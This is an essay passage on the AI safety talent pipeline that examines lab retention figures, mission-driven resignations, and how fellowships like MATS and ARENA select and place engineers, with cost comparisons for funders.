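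### Whether newcomers come to share the mission

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well (Fortune, 2026). His comparison is somewhat credible because he was criticising both companies and had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But it is one researcher's impression of two large workforces, and he may have spent most of his time with other researchers.

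Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, gives a similar account in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. But he worked with people who had chosen safety research, and his manager, Evan Hubinger, had been working on these problems for almost a decade, so we can infer little from their fear about an engineer who came from a payments company last year.

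Neither account separates people who arrived worried from people who became worried at work. Anthropic might have a concerned workforce because it hires concerned people, because colleagues persuade each other, or because people who aren't concerned leave. Asking new staff the same questions on their first day and a year later would help, provided the employer promised not to use the answers in promotion decisions. Otherwise new staff might claim to have adopted their manager's views to improve their chances of promotion.

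It is also unclear what "the mission" means to someone who learns it at a frontier lab. Basu reports in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that Anthropic tells prospective staff the mission is "what we're all here for" and that none of them are bystanders. Zvi thinks Anthropic's filing for investors plays down the danger from AI. An engineer who talked to Hubinger would hear something more alarming, since he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

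Newcomers may adopt their employer's strategy along with its concern about AI risk. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Many safety researchers Benton knows at AI companies feel trapped by the same reasoning, that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. An engineer could arrive with no opinion about AI risk and, within a year, be sincerely worried about it and convinced that her employer should build the most capable model. If a nonprofit later interviewed her, she would be concerned and well informed, but she might disagree with its strategy more than she would have before joining the lab.

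### What the retention figures can show

The most widely reported retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. The first column below is from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The second is from Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* and covers engineers.

| Company | Still there two years later | Engineers hired for each one lost |
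|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind only) | 1.17 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the company's mission for keeping staff. When Meta was offering some researchers enormous sums, he said it was trying "to buy something that cannot be bought".

SignalFire's figures can't support much of that. The firm tracks job moves through LinkedIn, as Shibu notes in *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies*, and people don't always update their profiles. TechRepublic mentions two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but whose public profiles didn't show it. Anthropic was also very small when it hired the people in the first column. If there were 100 of them, its lead over DeepMind would amount to two people. As an investor, SignalFire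 also has a commercial interest in the start-ups and hiring markets it describes.

The second column mostly measures growth. For example, a company with 1,000 engineers that loses 100 and hires 268 would hire 2.68 engineers for each one it loses. A company with 2,000 engineers that loses 100 and hires 117 would hire only 1.17 for each one it loses, even though it loses 5% of its engineers and the first company loses 10%. SignalFire cautioned against expecting established companies to grow as fast as young ones.

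Fashion may explain some of the rest. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that engineers want to work wherever the best current model is made. In these figures, people who joined Anthropic because Claude was good at programming would look just as loyal as people who joined because they feared human extinction.

Money is a stronger rival explanation for why staff have stayed in the years since. Very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what it would cost them, says Andrew Benson, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese account of a CNN report. Benson runs Hill.com, which tracks shareholdings in private companies and estimates that 96% of Anthropic's staff hold shares worth more than $1 million.

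Anthropic's accounts partly support him. On 30 June 2026, the shares covered by its outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than the option holders would have to pay for them. Roughly half of that, $48 billion, came from options that had not yet vested, meaning that the holders had not met all the conditions for exercising them (usually, remaining employed). Divided equally among 5,300 people, that would be about $9 million each. The real distribution is very unequal, and Benson expects a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 to do much better than a senior one who joined in 2026.

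Both explanations predict that people stay, so Anthropic's low turnover can't distinguish them. Departures among people whose shares have mostly vested would be more informative. These people have less to lose by leaving, and many will soon have cash to live on, because eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. If most of them are still at Anthropic at the end of 2027, Amodei's explanation will look better. METR's staff have no shares to wait for, so an engineer staying there for four years is clearer evidence that she likes the work or believes in it.

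### Leaving because of the mission

Commitment can also make people leave. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. An uncommitted engineer would almost certainly have waited until November for the equity to vest.

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but was still leading Anthropic's alignment science work. Benton, who was also very worried, joined METR. All three had similar fears and the same employer, so concern alone doesn't explain who left. Their judgement of Anthropic's strategy, and of where they could be useful, must have mattered more.

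Other resignations are harder to classify. According to Scripps News, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over the prospect of advertising in ChatGPT. That concern has little to do with catastrophic risk. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the same week, warning that "the world is in peril". He had led a team researching safeguards, but Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. His letter didn't say exactly why he was leaving, so counting him as someone who quit over strategy involves some guesswork.

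Public resignations make committed people seem to quit more often than they do. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, whereas an engineer who leaves for a higher salary usually only updates her profile. The field experiments on pay suggest that committed people are ordinarily less likely to quit, since BRAC's most socially motivated health promoters in Uganda stayed longer than the others. A committed engineer may be less likely to leave in a normal year but more likely to leave when her employer does something she thinks is wrong.

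A team that mixes committed staff with outsiders is less likely to lose everyone over the same event. Suppose METR decided to accept money from the labs it evaluates. Several committed evaluators might resign in protest, perhaps rightly. An infrastructure engineer who liked the job and the salary would probably stay, so the computing cluster would keep running while METR replaced the evaluators or reversed its decision. But she would be more likely than the evaluators to leave if a bank offered her 30% more. An employer that expects frequent changes of strategy has some reason to want both kinds of people.

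### Moving between labs and nonprofits

Much of the visible movement is between the labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Fortune (2024) argued that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless, partly because they feared being blamed for the results. Andrea Vallone, another senior safety researcher, has since left OpenAI to join Leike's team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

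Researchers best known for advancing AI's capabilities move just as readily. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the architecture behind modern language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also reports that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team. The moves of such famous researchers are a poor guide to what an engineer who maintains test software will do.

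Benton left Anthropic for METR, the kind of move that nonprofits most want. He argues that governments won't find the political will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wants to make sure the public knows about the risks.

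Someone with Benton's background could also make outside engineers more useful. A researcher who has spent years on a lab's safety team can decide which tests matter and explain them to a strong engineer who is new to them. METR would have to compete with the labs for every hire if it recruited only people like him. It could do more with the few it gets by pairing each one with two or three engineers from ordinary software companies.

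Movement from safety work to capability work is harder to observe, especially inside a lab. An engineer at Anthropic who transfers from a safety team to one that trains more capable models keeps the same employer, so a count of job changes between companies won't include her. These internal transfers may matter more than a few well-publicised moves between companies to anyone worried that outsiders will take their skills into capability work. A lab could publish the number of staff who move in each direction every year without naming anyone.

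### Comparing outsiders with community hires

MATS and BlueDot asked employers what they looked for in candidates, which doesn't show whether outside hires do better or worse than people from the EA community. Burks and colleagues found that referred workers quit less often, but being referred by a friend at a trucking company is very different from spending years in EA, so their finding doesn't answer the question either.

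A useful comparison would take engineers whom one employer hired for the same kind of job in the same period, and record how each first came to AI safety. It would track how long they took to work without close supervision, how reviewers who didn't know their background rated their work, how long they stayed and why they left. It should also record how much time colleagues spent helping them, because an outsider who becomes excellent after 300 hours of help may be a worse hire for a small organisation than one who becomes fairly good after 50.

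The employer's standards could distort a comparison between outsiders and hires from the community. Suppose it scores candidates out of 100 and accepts people from the community at 70, but is nervous about outsiders and accepts them only at 85. The outsiders it hires will probably do better on average, even if the two groups of applicants were equally good. Someone might conclude that outsiders make better engineers, when the difference arose because the employer rejected outsiders who scored between 70 and 85. Comparing only hires with similar scores would largely avoid this mistake.

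The other obstacle is sample size. In SignalFire's data, two-year retention is 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a study would need about 175 people in each group. That is roughly 350 engineers, or nearly two years of hiring for the whole technical safety field at about 185 hires a year. METR couldn't do this alone, but several nonprofits could pool their records or measure something that needs fewer people, such as how many weeks pass before a new engineer's code regularly gets through review without major changes.

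Anthropic has enough staff to run the study by itself. If it kept notes on how candidates answered the question about worthless shares, it could check whether those who answered most convincingly stayed longer, and whether they objected more often when they thought the company had made a mistake.

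## How training programmes and funding choices shape the supply

Many newcomers go through a training programme before their first job in AI safety. Fellowships are the default route for researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. The people who run and fund these programmes therefore help decide which engineers employers meet.

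### How a programme gets someone hired

A programme can help an engineer in four ways. Being selected from many applicants gives employers some evidence about her before she has done any work. The programme then teaches her or gives her supervised work to do. Someone who has watched her work can vouch for her afterwards, and she meets people who are hiring.

MATS does all four. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how it selects people, using application data from five cohorts. The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own website, so it may be an internal document rather than an official statement. Some of its written conclusions contradict its tables, and the tables are safer to rely on.

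*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of that analysis, counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A basic screen by an AI model removed about 200 of them. Scores from AI-graded rubrics then cut the remaining 1,991 to 804, whom the mentors and their teams reviewed. The mentors ranked 189, and MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of applicants.

Each fellow then works with a mentor and with a MATS research manager, who checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows present their results to people from the field at a symposium.

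In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. The sample was small and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that proof of ability and introductions matter at least as much as learning. An engineer with ten years' experience may need the reference and introductions but little of the teaching.

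### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

BlueDot's free course on AI strategy takes 30 hours, according to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. An engineer can finish it without leaving her job. It gives her context but doesn't test her engineering, so it can't produce the kind of reference employers trust most.

ARENA runs a five-week bootcamp in London. The first week covers the basics of neural networks and is optional. Participants program in pairs and learn to examine what happens inside models, train models with reinforcement learning, and build evaluations. They finish with a project. ARENA drew on material from MLAB, a similar bootcamp that Redwood Research ran in Berkeley in 2022.

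Research fellowships last longer and centre on a project with a mentor. The main part of MATS lasts 12 weeks, while Zurek spent six months on the field-building track of another fellowship, Astra. MATS paid its summer 2026 fellows $15,000, or $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals, while Anthropic's fellowship pays about three times as much per week.

| | BlueDot course | ARENA bootcamp | MATS fellowship |
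|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 hours | 5 weeks, full time | 12 weeks, full time |
| Whom it admits | People new to the field | 26 finishers from 571 applicants | 126 offers from 2,203 applicants |
| Money | Free | ARENA pays for food, housing and travel | $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and travel |
| Reported outcome | 37% of a 2022 cohort work full time in AI safety | 6 of 26 had safety jobs lined up | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in the field |

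The outcomes in the last row aren't comparable. BlueDot's 37% comes second-hand from *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, and is for an earlier course. ARENA counted jobs on the last day of the programme, when six participants had one, and all six had accepted before the programme started. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of ARENA. A count a year later would be a fairer test of a five-week course.

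There is better evidence that participants learn from ARENA. Their average rating of their own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten, and they estimated that learning the whole curriculum on their own would have taken almost ten weeks. Both figures are self-assessments. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

The same wiki puts the cost of each career change at $5,000 to $40,000, with ARENA's lighter approach at the low end and MATS's at the high end. That range looks out of date, because for winter 2027 MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, which together exceed $40,000 before housing, food, travel or staff costs.

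The programmes also draw applicants from one another. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, looks for people who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course, and MATS advises applicants to attend bootcamps like ARENA or ML4Good. A student can work through these programmes over a couple of years, but a senior engineer who followed all the advice would spend months on applications and at least 17 weeks on full-time training, possibly to prepare for a job she could already do, such as maintaining servers.

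### How many participants were engineers

Working engineers seem most likely to take part in ARENA, a programme that reports how many of its participants had more than a year of professional software experience.

| ARENA round | Participants | More than a year as a software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 5 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 6 |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 7 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 4 |

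That makes 22 out of 110, or 20%. The share who were outside engineers must be smaller, because ARENA recruits where people already know about AI safety, through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list. One of its two main selection criteria is how likely someone is to pursue AI safety. Without a record of who had ties to EA, it is hard to estimate how many of the 22 were outsiders.

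Only one participant in the latest round was working as a software engineer when it began, compared with seven in the previous round. Between the two rounds, applications rose from about 370 to 571, and the number of participants with or working towards a doctorate rose from seven to 12. Academics may be displacing engineers as competition increases. The drop in engineers could also be due to chance, or to fewer of them applying.

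MATS lists industry professionals among its fellows, from early-career engineers to technical leads, but doesn't give their share.

### Why the 80% isn't MATS's effect

In 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. Its newer figure is 75% of alumni from before 2026. The share may have fallen only because the larger group includes people who have had less time to find a job.

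Neither figure shows how many of these people MATS brought into the field. For that we would need to know where the same people would have ended up without it:

effect = share now in the field − share who would have been in it anyway

MATS looks for applicants who are committed to AI safety and have a research record and credible references. Many such people would have entered the field without the programme. Six ARENA participants, for example, already had jobs in it. The following table shows two hypothetical programmes with 100 places each.

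| | Admits committed insiders | Admits skilled outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| In the field afterwards | 80 | 40 |
| Would have been there anyway | 60 | 5 |
| Added by the programme | 20 | 35 |

The programme for outsiders has half the success rate but adds nearly twice as many people. Zurek similarly argues that fellows with less commitment may be less likely to stay in AI safety but may leave more room for a programme to make a difference. A funder who compares programmes by the share of alumni in the field will favour the programme whose participants need it least.

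It isn't clear what counts as working on AI safety, either. MATS reported that after its winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. The mentors may have been too pessimistic, or alumni may have taken longer than a year. Or the 80% may include people doing independent research on a grant, who are working on AI safety but haven't been hired by an employer.

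Asking alumni what would have happened without a programme helps only a little to show its effect. In one survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who were fairly sure with people who thought it was only a possibility.

MATS could use its waiting list to better measure the programme's effect. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 applicants who didn't get an initial offer. MATS could compare the share of them working in AI safety two years later with the share among the lowest-ranked fellows, since the two groups should be fairly similar. If the programme raised that share from 60% to 80%, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take two or three cohorts.

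### More fellows than jobs

Zurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programmes in 2026. The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 staff in September 2025, and its technical organisations probably hire around 185 people a year. That would be 11 to 14 fellows for every technical vacancy.

The ratio is probably an overestimate. Some people do two or three fellowships, and others go back to university or to jobs elsewhere. The field may also be growing faster than it was in 2025. But even if everyone did two fellowships, there would be five to seven people per vacancy, not counting engineers from outside.

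These numbers also make it unlikely that 80% of all fellows go on to AI safety jobs. If they did, 2,000 fellows would add 1,600 people in a year, and the field would more than double. Zurek thinks the share across all late-stage training fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

Zurek reports, citing her own unpublished research, that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The share of people who get a place somewhere can be higher, because one person can apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people each apply to five programmes with 1,500 places in total, the average acceptance rate is 3%, but 15% of the people get a place. Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so the limit is sometimes the number of applicants they consider good enough.

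Her review is the broadest recent account of the subject, but she notes that she had been in the field for four months when she published it, and that much of the information comes from MATS and a few other organisations that publish a lot.

### Programmes built for researchers

In 2025, a graduate of a selective pre-university fellowship argued that almost all AI safety training was designed for researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted 2% of applicants or less.

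He thought this did more than leave other jobs unfilled. People who complete research fellowships tend to stay in the field and often end up managing organisations or working on policy, although an employer might have found someone better at either. Fellowships also let graduates prove their commitment. He imagined two candidates for a management job. One had wanted to be a researcher, done MATS and risen to research manager. The other had managed people at a technology company, discovered AI safety in mid-career, pledged a tenth of her income to charity and started a local group. He said many employers would consider the first more committed, even though the fellowship was just a normal step in a research career.

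He based this on about 30 hours of research and conversations with roughly two dozen people, and rated his confidence between medium and low.

An experienced hiring manager replied that he would choose the researcher for a different reason: he could train her to manage people adequately, but he couldn't give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. His bar for commitment was low, and he found it hard to imagine a committed person failing to clear it. He had hired at least four people who looked less committed to EA than either candidate. But he admitted that he might have passed over two or three of them if whoever read their CVs hadn't realised what made them stand out, whereas everyone in the field knows what it means to do well at MATS.

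A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed that it was easier to teach leadership to technical people than the reverse. He once taught technical skills to non-technical people at an EA organisation, and all of them dropped out.

Both objections are much weaker against engineers, who already have technical skills. So does the original argument apply to them? MATS's application data allow a rough test, at least for research fellowships. In summer 2026, applicants to its largest track, for empirical research, received a combined score:

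score = 50% research skills + 35% technical skills + 15% soft skills

Software engineering made up 30% of the technical part, so it counted for only 10.5% of the total. If marks run from 0 to 100, an engineer who scores 100 for software finishes about five points ahead of an otherwise equal applicant who scores 50. The formula also multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects she had applied for. That would take 12 points off the total of an engineer with a research mark of 60, more than twice what she would gain by scoring 100 instead of 50 for software.

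This is a sensible way to choose researchers but a poor way to find someone to run a computing cluster. MATS did have a computing infrastructure track, which 277 people selected. Six of them (about 2%) received offers, compared with 6% on the empirical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the six may have ended up doing other work.

*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that references also worked against outsiders. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, 10.2% of those with one in the AI industry and 4.4% of those with one in another industry. People with AI safety referees may have been stronger in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reference itself. But an engineer whose best referee is her manager at a bank is in the group that mentors ranked least often, and one reason to do a fellowship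 is to get a better reference.

The part of the argument about commitment looks weaker. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses or research programmes, each applicant had taken part in. At this stage, the count barely predicted which applicants the mentors ranked. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one was ahead on this count about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

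MATS asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored how closely their answers matched a reference list. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth with the closest match and 3.8% of those in the fifth with the poorest. Most of this gap arose because low scorers often didn't reach the mentors. The question presumably tests familiarity with the field and agreement with its usual priorities more than concern about AI. An engineer who worries about AI every day could still put the risks in an unusual order, though she could probably learn the expected one from a short course.

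Research fellowships are a difficult route into AI safety for engineers, mainly because they favour research experience and references from people the selectors know. This matters less for general engineering posts, since adverts like METR's don't ask for a fellowship, though it matters more if the people who read CVs use fellowships to screen applicants quickly.

### What funders can choose between

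A funder who wants more engineers in AI safety must choose between training juniors and bringing in people who are already senior. Training juniors enlarges the pool, but employers have to supervise them. If each junior takes up a fifth of a senior's week for two years, supervision costs about $158,000 per junior at the middle of METR's pay range. Adding MATS's current stipend and compute brings this to about $200,000. If half of the juniors become senior, the total is about $400,000 for each new senior, ignoring the juniors' own salaries and the value of their work.

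The alternative is to pay an experienced engineer to spend six months learning the field, which costs about $143,000 at the bottom of METR's range. More engineers would apply, because they would not have to give up their income to try, and a larger share would probably pass. On these rough figures, retraining senior engineers is cheaper if more than about 36% of them end up in safety jobs. It would be less attractive for research posts, where they might need much longer to learn which experiments are worth running.

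Funders also influence whether programmes select for commitment or skill. Committed people are more likely to accept a job that pays less, so selecting for commitment raises the share of offers accepted. Selecting for skill enlarges the pool of candidates and raises the share who pass. In the invented comparison above, at $43,200 a place, the programme for committed insiders costs $216,000 for each person it adds, and the programme for skilled outsiders costs about $123,000. The second programme also trains 60 people who don't stay. ARENA acknowledges that its material is equally useful for general AI development, which is one reason it selects people who are likely to pursue AI safety.

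Programmes aren't very good at judging skill from applications. *MATS fellow selection* found that a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. Range restriction may explain part of this, because people with poor scores rarely got in. Mentors were also rating research, so the test might still predict who writes reliable infrastructure.

The last choice is whether to pay for programmes at all. The table shows roughly what $2 million would buy. It uses METR's salaries, the estimate by yams and colleagues that each manager lets an organisation take on five to ten researchers, and a guess that a search firm charges $100,000 per hire.

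| Use of $2 million | What it buys | Step it widens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | 46 places | The pool | Fellows already outnumber vacancies |
| Managers | Five for a year | The number of vacancies | Someone still has to pay the 25–50 people they could manage |
| Higher salaries | One or two extra engineers for a year at an employer like METR | The share who accept | Existing staff need the same rise |
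| Recruiters | 20 hires, if the searches succeed | The share who know of the job and apply | Engineers still have to pass |

Managers look like the best use of the money for an organisation that has funding for junior posts but nobody to supervise them. Recruiters may be better for an employer that wants experienced general engineers, since most of those engineers have probably never heard of it. Another 46 fellowships would help either employer the least. Zurek broadly agrees, but thinks new research programmes would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people or filled particular gaps.

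Funders may prefer training programmes partly because they have too few staff. Zurek reports that Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A single grant to MATS can help support a cohort of about 120 fellows, while funding one manager at each of five small organisations requires a grantmaker to understand all five. That would favour large programmes even if funding managers were a better use of the money.

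Training programmes could make some improvements at almost no cost. Zurek suggests that when programmes can't admit a strong candidate, they refer that person directly to the later rounds of other programmes. They could refer engineers to employers with general vacancies in the same way. An applicant who narrowly misses a fellowship, with very high software scores but low research scores, may be exactly what an infrastructure team wants.

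### Programmes for experienced professionals

Zurek mentions several organisations that help experienced people move into AI safety by offering career advice and events, namely Successif, Probably Good, Consultants For Impact and High Impact Professionals. This help increases the share of experienced people who know of the jobs and apply, but it doesn't give an engineer supervised work or a reference from someone who has seen her code. Zurek thinks the field still lacks anything that gives large numbers of experienced people a chance to build credibility and then connects them with employers.

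New tracks at the fellowships haven't filled this gap for engineers. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders and another for biosecurity, and moved from two cohorts a year to three.

Money is an obstacle. An engineer with total pay of $375,000 would earn about $87,000 in 12 weeks. If she took a fellowship with MATS's latest stipend instead, she would give up about $67,000, less the value of free housing and meals, and might have to resign first. Grants for career changes exist, but *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one person who had made the move found them opaque and difficult to navigate from outside. Only three of its interviewees had obtained such a grant or a paid fellowship. Organisations that match candidates with employers also reported being short of capacity.

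An engineer gives up much less to train part-time. One programme teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays, and its participants studied for another three hours and 25 minutes a week for most of the programme. On average, they gave themselves a 42% chance of completing the curriculum on their own. Only 19 people responded, but the format would let an engineer find out whether she liked the work before risking her job. She would still lack a reference for full-time work, which a short contract with a safety organisation could provide.

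### Practice on real codebases

A proposal from MATS' interviews in late 2025 would make fellowships more like engineering jobs. Fellows would share a computing cluster and a large codebase, navigate software that other people had written, submit changes for review, and coordinate with others changing the same code. Most fellows now work on their own research projects, which teach little of this.

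The proposal would teach juniors what experienced outsiders already know. An engineer who has spent eight years on a bank's payment system has enough practice with large codebases and mainly lacks AI safety context. She can probably learn enough of that for a general engineering post in a few weeks, whereas a fellow is unlikely to become a good software engineer in 12 weeks. If employers do want people who can work in production code, it may be quicker to teach experienced engineers about AI safety than to train fellows as engineers.

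A shared codebase would also need someone to review the fellows' changes, and the field is short of experienced reviewers. A fellowship could hire outside engineers on six-month contracts to maintain the cluster and review the code. The engineers would learn the field from the fellows' experiments, and the mentors would see their work every week. At the end, each engineer could ask a mentor for a reference.
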